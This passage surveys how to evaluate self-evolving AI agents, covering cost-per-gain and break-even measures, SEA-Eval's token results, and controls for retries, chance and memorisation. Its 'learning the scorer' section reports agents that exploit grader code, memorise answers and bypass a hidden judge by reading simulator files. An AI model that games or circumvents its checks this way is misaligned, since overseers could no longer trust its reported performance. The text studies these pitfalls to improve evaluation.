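| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Price differences between kinds of token; other services |
| Time | Seconds or hours from start to finish | How many computers or agents were working at once |
| Tool calls | Web searches, program runs and similar actions | Differences in cost between one call and another |
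| Stored memory | Size of the agent's notes, skills and tools | How often the agent reads them |
| Money | The bill, at current prices | Unpaid work; later price changes |
| Human time | Reviewing, labelling and correcting | Time spent waiting in case the agent needs help |

Token counts depend on the harness. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in one harness and 4.8 million in another. Most of the tokens in such long runs are text that the harness resends with every call. Stored memory can increase token use in the same way. Keeping a skill on disk takes almost no resources, but a harness that puts every skill in the prompt sends all of them with each call.

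### Cost-per-Gain and Tool Productivity

Gao and colleagues relate cost to improvement with a measure called Cost-per-Gain:

$$\text{CPG}_t = \frac{\text{total cost}_t}{\text{performance gain}_t+\epsilon}$$

Lower values are better. Cost can be in any unit, gain is the improvement over the baseline by time $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Agent A, the invented agent that processes expense claims, had a bill of $1,900 and gained 30 points, or about $63 per point. Agent B had a bill of $240 and gained 4 points, or $60 per point, so B looks slightly more efficient. Adding the clerk's time at $30 an hour raises the cost per point to $64 for A and about $148 for B. Both bills also include the cost of processing 500 claims, which the company would have paid even if the agents had learned nothing.

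Cost-per-Gain is unreliable when the gain is small. With three fewer correct answers on the final test, B's gain would be 1 point and its Cost-per-Gain would be $240. With five fewer, its gain would be −1 point and its Cost-per-Gain would be −$240. Since lower is better, B would then rank ahead of every agent that improved, even though it got worse.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* uses the inverse, gain per extra million tokens, and has the same difficulty. One method, which showed the agent its recent history, lowered the score by 0.084 points and used 108 million extra tokens. Another, which stored rules only after several episodes supported them, lowered it by 0.092 points and used 1.5 million. Their efficiency scores were −0.0008 and −0.0602, so the method that wasted about 70 times as many tokens looks much better. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) marks the ratio as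 not applicable when there is no gain. This avoids misleading rankings, but an average over the remaining cases would leave out the failures, so a report should still include the costs and gains themselves.

Even when all the gains are positive, the agent with the highest gain per token may not be the best one. In the trading tests, SkillOpt gained the most per token, but SkillBoost gained 45.5% more in total, using 2.4 times as many extra tokens. A bank might gladly pay for the additional tokens to get the larger gain.

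A few expensive failures can also account for most of the total cost. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an expensive model writes skills that a cheap model can use to control an embodied agent. The median successful attempt to produce a skill cost $6.69. Including failed attempts, some of which cost more than $100, the average was $55 per finished skill, about eight times as much.

Failures also add to the cost of using an agent. Gao and colleagues cite a study of software repair in which failed attempts cost about four times as much as successful ones. Suppose a success costs $1 and a failure $4. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks spends $3.67 per solved task, and one that solves 80% spends $2. Learning to solve more tasks can therefore save a lot of money even if the agent gets no faster at the tasks it could already do.

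Tool Productivity relates improvement to the cost of tools:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{\Delta\text{score}}{\sum_i \text{cost}(\text{tool}_i)}$$

where $\Delta\text{score}$ is the gain and the sum covers every tool call. If $10 of searches raises an agent's score by 5 points, its Tool Productivity is 0.5 points per dollar. Another version divides accuracy by the number of calls. It has the weakness that an agent can improve its score by making fewer calls, whether or not it gets better at the task. *AdaTIR* (2026), a method for training models to use tools sparingly, raised Tool Productivity by 124% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It cut tool calls by 44%, which would have raised the measure by 80% even with no change in accuracy. Accuracy did in fact rise by 6.6 points, which readers can tell because the paper reports accuracy and the number of calls as well.

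Training an agent to make fewer tool calls can lead it to stop using tools almost entirely. *CARE-PO* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters, trained with an earlier method of this kind, fell to 0.01 tool calls per attempt after 300 training steps. Two smaller models trained the same way did not collapse. An agent that almost never uses a tool can have very high Tool Productivity while failing every task that needs one.

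### When learning pays for itself

If an agent becomes cheaper to run, the learning cost is recovered after enough later tasks. *AgentEvolver* (2026) writes the net saving after $n$ uses as

$$\Delta C(n) = n(c_0-c_1)-C_{\text{dev}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the costs per use before and after the change, and $C_{\text{dev}}$ is the cost of developing and testing it. Setting the saving to zero gives the break-even point:

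$$n^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{dev}}}{c_0-c_1}$$

Suppose an agent spends $600 learning to process insurance forms, and its cost per form falls from 50 cents to 30 cents. It breaks even after 600/0.20 = 3,000 forms. If the developer reports only the $100 spent on writing updates and omits the other $500, the break-even point appears to be 500 forms. If the agent keeps learning at a cost of 5 cents per form, the saving falls to 15 cents and the break-even point rises to 4,000 forms. If there is no ongoing learning cost but the insurer redesigns the form after 2,000 forms, making the lessons useless, the agent has saved only $400 for the $600 spent.

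Falling prices also delay the break-even point, because the developer has already paid for the learning at the old price. If the price of running the model halves right after the learning, each form saves 10 cents instead of 20, and the agent needs 6,000 forms to break even. *TRACER* (2026) gives a similar calculation for an agent that learns which tool results to keep in view. Training costs $2,800 and saves about 39,000 tokens per session. At 1,000 sessions a day, it breaks even after 24 days if a million tokens cost $3, and after 42 days if they cost about $1.70. The estimate leaves out maintenance, retries and any change in the agent's success rate.

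The formula assumes that the agent's work is equally good before and after. If its accuracy changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a tester can compare the cost per correct answer instead. The two versions cost the same when $(C_{\text{dev}}+nc_1)/(np_1)=c_0/p_0$, which gives

$$n^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{dev}}}{c_0\,p_1/p_0-c_1}$$

Suppose the same $600 raises accuracy on the forms from 60% to 80% but also raises the cost per form from 50 to 60 cents. The agent breaks even after 9,000 forms. If the cost per form rises to 70 cents instead, the agent never breaks even, because each correct answer costs more than before. This calculation treats a wrong answer as worthless but harmless, so it would not suit an agent that can send money to a stranger.

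In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) applied this test to a system that designs new agents and keeps the best one. Compared with the best human-designed agents, the new ones broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of four question sets, and never on the other two. One of the latter two was a set of multilingual mathematics problems, on which the better design methods raised accuracy from 38% to between 52% and 54%. Even this gain didn't pay for itself, because the new agents cost so much more to run.

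Other published estimates are more favourable. *ML-Agent* (2025) spent $323 on training and typically needed a few thousand runs to recover it. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent first improved its own method of improving skills. This step used about as many tokens as optimising eleven skills. Spread over the 83 skills the agent then worked on, it added less than 15% to the tokens used for each. For a developer who needs only five skills, the same step would more than triple the tokens used per skill.

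All these figures depend on how much use the agent will get, which developers often don't know. *AgentEvolver* measured how much time one of its changes saved per use, but gave no break-even point because the full development cost and the amount of future use were unknown.

### SEA-Eval's design and results

SEA-Eval, by Jiang and colleagues, treats a drop in token use as its main evidence of learning. An agent that has learned from a task should need fewer tokens the next time. If its success rate holds steady but its token use doesn't fall, they call this "pseudo-evolution".

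The benchmark has 32 tasks (12 easy, 18 normal and 2 hard). The agent works in a web browser or on the computer itself, for example managing files. Each task has one or two details that testers can change, such as a file name or a search term. The tasks form 92 streams, of which 32 are correlated, 30 are orthogonal and 30 are implicit-intent. A correlated stream runs one task three times and then two variants of it. An orthogonal stream puts three unrelated tasks between the first attempt at a task and a later attempt at the same task or a variant. The paper doesn't explain how an implicit-intent stream is built. Its table of streams omits that kind and lists the two versions of the orthogonal stream separately.

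There are also two noise conditions. The agent starts with an empty memory in the clean condition and with 20 randomly chosen skills unrelated to the stream in the noisy one, which tests whether it can still find what it needs. The published results cover only the easy streams, and none are labelled as coming from the noisy condition.

The table shows average token use, in thousands, on the easy correlated streams. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which ran on GPT-5.5.

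| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Change, first to third run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | −68% | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | −41% | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | −36% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | −60% | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | −10% | 85.0% |

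Apart from Hermes, the agents succeeded 85% to 96.7% of the time. GenericAgent and OpenClaw differed by only one success out of 60 tasks, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent.

The evidence about learning is less clear than this difference in cost. GenericAgent's average token use fell by 68% and OpenClaw's by 41%. Jiang and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, saying that OpenClaw's use barely decreased. That is true of its median task, so a few expensive tasks probably account for most of the fall in its average, but GenericAgent's 68% is also an average and should be compared with the 41%. Claude Code's token use fell by 60%, close to GenericAgent's fall, and on the second variant it used fewer tokens than GenericAgent did.

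The two agents differ more on the orthogonal streams. After three unrelated tasks, GenericAgent's median token use was 35% lower on the same task and 29% lower on a variant. OpenClaw's was 13% lower on the same task but 22% higher on a variant.

The testing conditions also differed. To save time and money, Jiang and colleagues stopped Hermes, Claude Code and Codex after 15 minutes but set no such limit for GenericAgent or OpenClaw. Stopping a run early could lower both an agent's success rate and its token count.

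### Whether falling token use means real learning

Total token counts can be misleading because token use and cost can fall at different rates. Many services cache (store) text that a model has already read and charge less to read it again. *SelfSearch* (2026) lists prices for GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million tokens of new input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output.

*GenericAgent* (2026) reports enough detail to check how caching affects its results. The agent did a series of nine similar research tasks on GitHub. It first wrote itself a procedure, then turned the procedure into code from the sixth task on. Its token use fell by 90%, from 222,000 on the first task to 23,000 on the last, and cached text made up about 83% of the total on both. At the Luna prices, with newly stored text counted as new input, its bill would have fallen by 71% over the first five tasks, while its token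 count fell by 84%. When it switched to code, its token count fell by only 28%, but its bill would have fallen by 55%, mostly because the model wrote less. GenericAgent's improvement remains after accounting for caching, but caching changes how large each step looks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that caching makes the figures for Claude Code and Codex hard to interpret.

Token use can also fall because an agent has taken a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer to a repeated task, so the repeat took very few tokens, but the memorised answer didn't help with variants. An agent that gives up early also saves tokens. Jiang and colleagues' results table gives one success rate for the whole stream, so readers can't tell from it whether success fell along with token use, though the project's website marks the failures on each task. To account for this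 problem, *SelfSearch* compares costs both on all tasks and on only those that both versions of the agent solved.

An agent whose token use stays steady may still have learned something. Jiang and colleagues point out that Codex used so few tokens at first that it had little left to save. An agent may also learn that a task needs more care. If Agent A had learned to check every bank account, its token use would have risen. Its habit of skipping checks on small claims would have saved tokens but made it less safe, so a measure based on token savings would rate the more dangerous agent as the better learner.

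The GenericAgent paper proposes that lower token use corresponds to better performance on long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* offers only weak support for this. It ranked attempts at the same task by token use and found that the fifth using the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth using the most. Stuck agents tend to keep working, so failure may cause high token use rather than result from it.

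Falling token use is therefore good evidence of learning when the tasks vary, success holds steady and the agent still does the necessary checks. SEA-Eval's variants help with the first condition. To cover the other two, it would need to report success at each position in the stream and test for skipped checks.

SEA-Eval also shares eight of its twelve authors with *GenericAgent*, one of the agents it tests. One of the eight, Jiaqing Liang, led GenericAgent's core design. Liang and another of the eight, Yanghua Xiao, hold senior scientific posts at Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, whose staff developed GenericAgent jointly with Fudan University. SEA-Eval lists only Fudan as its authors' affiliation. GenericAgent's designers set out to reduce token use, and SEA-Eval treats falling token use as the mark of real evolution. The overlap doesn't make the results wrong, and the data for each task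 are public, but an independent team should repeat the comparison with the same time limit for every agent.

### What a fixed budget changes

Most benchmarks don't enforce a limit on how much agents can spend while they evolve. Gao and colleagues list this as a gap, since real users have limited money and time. Higher spending often improves scores. On a set of *Skill∞* tasks chosen because optimisation had helped with them, agents passed 12.5% of tests without a skill, 47.5% when they could try one revised version of a skill, and 82.5% when they could try eight. The last seven versions added 35 points, as many as the starting skill and the first revision combined. For a user whose budget covers only one revised version, the 47.5% score is the relevant one.

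A budget should specify whether learning and use share the same allowance. Suppose an agent has 10 million tokens for 100 tasks that take 100,000 tokens each. Without learning, it has just enough to finish. If it uses 3 million tokens to learn how to do each task in 60,000, it finishes with 1 million left. If it uses 5 million to learn the same thing, it runs out after 83 tasks. The two learners would look identical if learning had a separate, unlimited allowance.

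Limiting agents to the same number of rounds doesn't equalize their token use. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), 40 rounds of evolution on programming tasks used 49 million tokens with HyperAgents and 208 million with a method that used predictions to revise each proposed change. The paper therefore also compares four related methods at a common budget of 146 million tokens. A version that revised only selected changes outperformed the others by 3% to 4%. Giving a baseline the same budget is also an experimental control.

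The budget can affect which method performs best. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its method, SkillPlumber, used 1.7 to 2 times as many tokens as two other methods and fixed more of the tasks that an agent had initially failed, at a similar cost per fixed task. A tight budget might stop SkillPlumber before it fixed more tasks than the others, so testers should report results at several budgets.

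Whether a benchmark limits time or money also matters. In *AgentSLABench* (2026), which limits both, a programming agent used 95% of its time allowance but only 15% of its money. Halving the money would have made no difference, but a slightly shorter time limit would have caused failures. The benchmark lowers the score for a success that goes over budget, whereas SEA-Eval stopped the run at 15 minutes, so an agent that needed 16 got no credit.

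## Testing whether a gain comes from self-evolution

An agent's score can rise over a task stream even if nothing it stored helped. It may have had more attempts or more computing power, or it may have been lucky. To measure how much the updates contributed, a tester compares the evolving agent with versions that get the same number of attempts and the same computing power but no updates.

### Six other explanations for a rising score

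| Explanation | How it raises the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent eventually succeeds without learning from its failures | An agent that gets as many attempts but keeps nothing |
| More computation | The agent thinks or searches for longer | An agent that can spend the same tokens and time on the test tasks |
| Chance | One run happens to go well | Several complete runs of every version, each starting from scratch |
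| Choosing the best run | The report leaves out the worse runs | Choose on validation tasks, test once on other tasks, and report every run |
| Memorised tasks | The agent stores answers instead of methods | New tasks, or old tasks with changed details |
| Learning the scorer | The agent satisfies checks that have little to do with the task | A hidden scorer, and a second scorer that works differently |

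The effect of extra attempts can be large. If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent with a 30% chance of solving each task per attempt solves 66% of tasks within three attempts, even if it learns nothing from its failures. The gain from retrying is usually smaller in practice because the agent can't solve some tasks however often it tries.

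Several of these explanations can apply at once. An agent that submits its work to a scorer 200 times gets more attempts, uses more computation and learns more about the scorer. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot agents, raises a further problem specific to simulations, where an agent may read information from the simulator that a real robot would never have.

### One complete experiment

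Suppose a tester wants to know whether Agent H gets better at warranty claims by practising on them. The experiment has four arms, each a version of the agent run under different conditions. All four use the same base model, tools and 200 test claims. Two scorers, written by different people, grade every answer, and the agent sees neither.

| Arm | Practice | At the test | First scorer | Second scorer |
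|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None | One attempt per claim | 50% | 50% |
| Matched budget | None | Spends the practice tokens on extra attempts, then picks one answer | 58% | 57% |
| Unrelated experience | Travel bookings; keeps its updates | One attempt per claim | 51% | 51% |
| Evolving | Warranty claims; keeps its updates | One attempt per claim | 68% | 64% |

Practice seems to add 18 points under the first scorer, but the agent could have gained 8 of them by using the same number of tokens on extra attempts, which leaves 10. Under the second scorer, the difference is 7 points. The agent that practised on travel bookings gained only 1 point, so the benefit depends on practising with warranty claims, not merely on having more notes in view.

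The agent in the matched-budget arm has to be able to spend its tokens on the test claims. If it practised and then deleted its notes, it would use the same budget but perform exactly like the frozen agent, so the control would add no information. It also has to pick its answer without help from either scorer, because a company handling a new claim has no answer key.

The tester then repeats the whole experiment $R$ times, each time with a new order of practice claims and a new set of test claims that all the arms share. The estimated gain is the average difference between the evolving arm and the matched-budget arm:

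$$G=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(S_r^{\text{evolving}}-S_r^{\text{matched}}\right)$$

Suppose the second scorer finds differences of 10, 4, 9, 3 and 9 points in five repetitions. The average is 7, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11. A tester who ran the experiment only once could have reported a gain as small as 3 points or as large as 10.

### What retries achieve on their own

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate apps on simulated Android phones. One of its 128 tasks asks the agent to find details of an apartment, look up a company's address, work out the commute and record the result in a notes app. An agent that fails a task can try again, up to three attempts in total. Some agents have long-term memory, which carries lessons from one attempt to the next.

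| Agent | Long-term memory | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | +21.9 points |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% | 10.2% | +4.7 points |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | +14.9 points |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | +19.5 points |

Long-term memory may account for only a small part of Agent-S2's gain of 21.9 points, although Liu and colleagues credit memory with the gain. Retries alone added 14.9 points for M3A and 19.5 for T3A. Liu and colleagues also write that agents without long-term memory rarely recover from failure, with recovery rates of 0.8% to 4.4%, but they report rates of 20.7% for T3A and 16.3% for M3A, not far below Agent-S2's 21.5%.

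Removing the memory from Agent-S2 is a better test, because the rest of the agent stays the same. On a subset of 40 tasks, its success rate within three attempts fell from 45% to 25% without the memory. Half of that loss was already present on the first attempt, where success fell from 27.5% to 17.5%. The agent may have been using lessons from earlier tasks, or the first-attempt drop may be chance, since 10 points is only four tasks. Retries added 17.5 points with the memory and 7.5 without it. By this estimate, memory increased the gain from retrying by about 10 points, which is also only four tasks.

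The agents had equal numbers of attempts but used different amounts of computation. Agent-S2 used about 42,000 tokens per step, and M3A used about 13,000. When Liu and colleagues limited the tokens for each episode, Agent-S2 solved no tasks, while M3A solved 21.9% within three attempts.

Retries do not always help this much. *EvoLink-Bench* reports recovery from retries separately from the effect of retained information, and its retries recovered little. One likely reason is that retrying does not restore a fact or file that the agent has lost from an earlier task.

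### When restarts are an unfair baseline

A common control splits the evolving agent's time into several fresh attempts and keeps the best one. Wang and colleagues found that this control can make learning look better than it is, because some agents need more time to produce anything than a short attempt allows.

In their simulated tests, an agent writes a program that controls a robot. It can also keep a library of code and notes from earlier tasks. Let $L$ be its score in one long session with the library, $N$ its score in one long session without it, and $B$ its score from the best of three short attempts without it, each a third as long. Then

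$$L-B=(N-B)+(L-N)$$

Here $N-B$ is the effect of working without a restart, and $L-N$ is the effect of the library. Comparing only $L$ with $B$ mixes the two effects.

On RoboLab, a set of 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, the long session lasts two hours and each short attempt lasts 40 minutes. GPT-5.6-sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes and Gemini-3.6-flash after 36. These two models scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher with three short attempts than with one long session. The other three models usually needed an hour or more for a first success, and they scored 5 to 24 points lower when their time was split. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but in only 10% of its 40-minute attempts. If short attempts were the only baseline for Kimi-k3 with its library, a tester would credit the library with points that came from having time to finish.

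A control that restarts the agent is fair only if each restart is long enough for the agent to succeed. A long session without stored experience avoids this problem, and running both controls shows how much restart length matters.

### Relevant experience or any experience

An agent with a library has more text in its context and has had more practice than one without, even if the library is irrelevant. *MC-EvoBench*, the Minecraft benchmark that found no stable transfer, separates these effects with four conditions: no experience, experience of a related task, the same related experience in shuffled order, and experience of an unrelated task. The world and inventory then reset, so only what the agent has stored carries over. The table shows the average share of the task's stages that the agent completed across five runs with different random seeds.

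| Experience before the test | Crafting with another kind of wood | Making a wooden tool | Making a stone tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Related | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Related, shuffled | 50% | 24% | 7.5% |
| Unrelated | 20% | 16% | 2.5% |

Agents with related experience did better than agents with unrelated experience on all three tests, but never better than agents with no experience. A tester who compared only the related and unrelated groups would have concluded that relevant practice helps. The full table suggests that stored experience of any kind tended to hurt performance on the tool tests, and that unrelated experience hurt it most.

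Even this is uncertain, because five seeds are too few for results that vary so much. On the wood test in *MC-EvoBench*, the related arm is 5 points ahead of the average of the shuffled and unrelated arms, with a 95% confidence interval from −72 to +82. Without one lucky seed, it is 19 points behind. Most of the agents in the benchmark's direct tests also got stuck in the first stages of collecting wood and crafting, so a useful lesson about a later stage might not have affected their results.

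The three arms with experience took the same number of steps in the game but used different amounts of computation. Before the stone-tool test, agents with related experience called their planning model about 25 times on average, compared with 16 for agents in the other two arms. If they had performed best, the extra planning would have been another possible reason.

### Chance and the best of several runs

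Two runs of the same agent can differ by more than many published gains. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested a robot agent on the same nine tasks in two batches of 45 attempts, both before it had learned anything. It succeeded in 66% of attempts in one batch and 52% in the other. Chance can easily produce a 14-point gap with this few attempts.

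Testing the final agent many times removes only some of this variation. An early lucky success may lead the agent to write a good note that shapes everything it does later, and retesting that agent cannot show what would have happened without the luck. Suppose final ability varies between complete evolution runs with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and each test adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. With $R$ runs and $m$ tests of each, the standard error of the average score is

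$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{Rm}}$$

If $\sigma_e$ is 6 points and $\sigma_t$ is 3, testing one evolved agent ten times gives a standard error of 6.1 points. Evolving five agents and testing each twice takes the same number of tests but reduces the error to 2.8. It also requires four more evolution runs, which is probably why many studies do only one.

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole process, including building the library, three times in most of their comparisons. Gao and colleagues averaged three runs in EvoAgentBench and reported standard errors. Single runs are harder to interpret. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system whose best agent solved 56.7% of 60 software tasks in a single run, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The same system's rise from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 held-out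 tasks is somewhat better evidence, because there were more tasks and they weren't used to choose the agent.

An agent that tries several changes and keeps the one with the highest score can appear to improve by chance alone. Suppose it tries ten changes that have no effect, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will look like an improvement of about 3 points. If the agent keeps that change and tries ten more, it can seem to improve round after round while its ability stays the same.

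*RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for self-improving agents, classifies the agents' behaviour as improvement, exploration or shortcuts. One shortcut is to adjust one setting after another and treat any rise in the development score as an improvement. Some agents were more careful and reran an inherited solution before editing it, to see whether it reproduced its recorded score.

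The same bias arises when researchers run an agent several times and publish the best result. They should use validation tasks to choose the run, as they would to choose a checkpoint. The baseline should get the same number of runs and the same selection method, as in SEAR, where the validation score determines which of the three short attempts counts.

### Memory, feedback and memorised layouts

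Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, tested what a robot agent needs to keep in order to improve. Their benchmark, PhysRSI-eval, uses simulated tasks such as pouring liquid into a cup and plugging in a charger. Between attempts, the agent revises a workspace of notes, code and skills. GPT-6 Astra completed 12 sequences of six attempts each, covering six tasks, with the objects in different places each time. The table counts successes in the last three attempts of each sequence.

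| What the agent could use from earlier attempts | Successes |
|---|---|
| Workspace, grader's feedback, images and record of actions | 15 of 36 |
| Workspace and grader's feedback only | 17 of 36 |
| Everything except the images | 12 of 36 |
| Everything except the grader's feedback | 5 of 36 |
| Nothing | 3 of 36 |

An agent that keeps nothing is only retrying, so the rise from 3 successes to 15 is good evidence that retained experience helped. The workspace and the grader's feedback seem to have been enough, since adding the images and the record of actions did not increase successes.

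The fall from 15 to 5 without the grader's feedback shows that the agent relied on that feedback, but it can't show whether the agent had learned the task or only the grader's rules. The agent may have been exploiting the grader. A simpler explanation is that the feedback included whether it had succeeded and why it had failed, and without this the agent had less information for correcting its mistakes.

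Li and colleagues then froze the workspaces and tested them on new layouts without feedback or further revision. The agent succeeded in 25 of 60 tests, or 42%, the same rate as in the last three attempts with everything available. The stored work was therefore useful without a grader to guide the agent. But the tests used the same grading rules, so the agent might have learned habits that satisfied those rules and nothing else.

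The tests also showed signs of memorisation. Agents that practised on a single layout succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on that layout but only 27 of 60 on others. Changing the layouts is an easy way to detect memorisation, and GDPevo's supply of new tasks can be used to do the same for office work.

### Learning the scorer

Huang and colleagues changed the scorer to separate learning a task from learning how it is scored. They used 25 simulated robot tasks from RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, while Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, studied the robot's attempts and wrote a library of skills and notes over five rounds. In one arm, Claude Code saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also read the scoring code and saw partial scores.

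In 16 of the tasks, the scoring code did not match the instruction. In one button-pressing task, the code required the robot to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, but the instruction did not mention this. Huang and colleagues rewrote the scoring code for these tasks to check only what the instructions asked for, then scored the same 320 test attempts from each arm with both versions.

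| What Claude Code saw while writing the library | Original scoring code | Rewritten scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| Scoring code and partial scores as well | 51.6% | 45.0% |

Reading the scoring code gave the agent a 24-point lead, which disappeared when the scoring matched the instructions. On the button task, the agent passed all 20 tests under the original scoring code and none under the new code. On the nine tasks where the original code already matched the instructions, reading it gave no clear advantage (80.6% versus 83.3%).

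In another test on ten tasks, Claude Code read the rewritten code instead. With the resulting library, the robot succeeded in 65% of attempts when judged by the rewritten code, but only 13.5% when judged by the original. For example, it no longer set a bottle upright after pouring from it, which only the original code required.

What an agent learns from a scorer can still be useful. If the scorer reveals that the user really wants two blue presses, the fault lies with the instruction. Huang and colleagues agree and argue that such rules belong in the instructions, where every agent can read them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The gap between the arms shrank by 25.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 54.4), and the rewritten code reflects the researchers' own reading of the instructions.

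Results on new tasks support this interpretation, though. On ten tasks that neither library covered, with 200 attempts per condition, the agent succeeded 65 times with no library, 80 times with a library written from successes and failures, and 71 times with a library written from those and the scoring code. About a third of the notes in the libraries written with the scoring code referred to that code, so those notes would be of little use on other tasks.

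Hiding the scorer reduces the problem, but agents may still get around it. In SEAR, a separate judge holds the test positions and the scoring rules, and the agent can't reach either directly. Wang and colleagues still found agents bypassing this restriction, for instance by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends keeping the check on success outside anything the agent can change. An agent may also work out what a hidden scorer rewards by submitting many versions and comparing the results, so a second scorer is useful even when the first stays hidden.

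A tester can also vary how much feedback the agent gets. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* compares its full method with control versions that can still run their own practice tests but get no feedback from the official evaluation. Any difference between them then comes from that feedback, not from testing itself.

### Writing a useful update and using one

After these controls, a gain may still have two sources. The agent may write good updates, or it may be good at using whatever updates it has. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two abilities by letting one model do the tasks and another write the updates. If model $m$ does the tasks and model $w$ writes the updates, the gain is

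$$\Delta(m,w)=\text{Perf}(m,H_{m,w})-\text{Perf}(m,H_0)$$

where $H_0$ is the starting harness and $H_{m,w}$ is the harness after the updates. They measure writing by averaging the gain over a fixed set of $K$ task models, and use by taking the largest gain over a fixed set of writers:

$$\text{writing}(w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\Delta(m,w),\qquad \text{use}(m)=\max_{w}\Delta(m,w)$$

Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, covering software repair, tool use and tasks with reusable skills, results with updates from the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points. On the skills benchmark, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.3 for updates by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, both models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised Opus's score from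 0.67 to 1.

The choice of task model mattered much more. The table shows gains on software repair and how often each model opened a skill and followed it on the skills benchmark.

| Task model | Repairs solved before updates | Gain | Attempts in which it opened a skill | Followed the skill once open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | +4.4 points | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | +19.3 points | 96% | 35% |
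| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | +15.8 points | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | +2.4 points | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | +2.8 points | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | +2.6 points | 96% | 76% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-level models benefit most. Strong models have less room to improve, and weak ones often fail to open a skill or follow it. Qwen3-32B sometimes chose the right skill but requested it in the wrong format, so the skill's text never reached the model.

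This pattern is clearest in software repair. On the skills benchmark, Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, as much as Opus, while Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 even though it opened skills almost every time. The measure of use also takes the best result from three writers, so chance inflates it just as it inflates the best of several runs.

SEAR's robot results fit the general pattern. Across 25 combinations of model and task family, a library raised scores by an average of 12 points when the model scored between 30% and 80% without one. The average gain was 3 points when the model scored below 30% without a library, and 0.9 points when it scored above 80%.

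*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between writers. Nine models each rewrote the harness for the same task model, using feedback from 160 visible tasks. On 448 held-out tasks, the starting harness scored 29.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's version raised this by 16.6 points and Gemma-4-31B's by 6.2. A harness built by people scored 47.5.

In the study by Lin and colleagues, writers added skills, and in one benchmark also prompts and memories, to a harness that already worked. In Evo-Bench, writers could instead rewrite the code of a harness that could only run commands and submit an answer. Most of the gain in Evo-Bench came from web research and other search tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol's version raised the score from 11.7 to 44.5. On office tasks, it raised the score by only 3.2 points. Writing ability may therefore matter more when the harness lacks something important.

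Evo-Bench's task selection also widens the gap. Huang and colleagues had four models write a range of harnesses, then selected tasks on which the better harnesses tended to score higher. This makes the benchmark sensitive to harness quality, but the differences would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Three of those four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, took the top three places on the leaderboard. They may be the best at writing harnesses, or the selection may have favoured tasks that suit the kind of harness they write.

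*RSI-Env* also found that stronger outside models did not consistently write better improvements. Choosing which updates to keep is a separate ability from writing them, since the trading agents in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* wrote better drafts than the ones they kept.

Swapping skill libraries between models shows why a single score for self-evolution can mislead. On RoboLab, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with the library it had written and 60.6% with another model's. An ordinary test would include only the first two scores, which suggest that stored skills do not help this model. The third score shows that it can benefit from skills written by another model. The 4.5-point drop with its own library is small enough that it could be chance, but Wang and colleagues also found that libraries can do harm by carrying a mistaken belief into later tasks.

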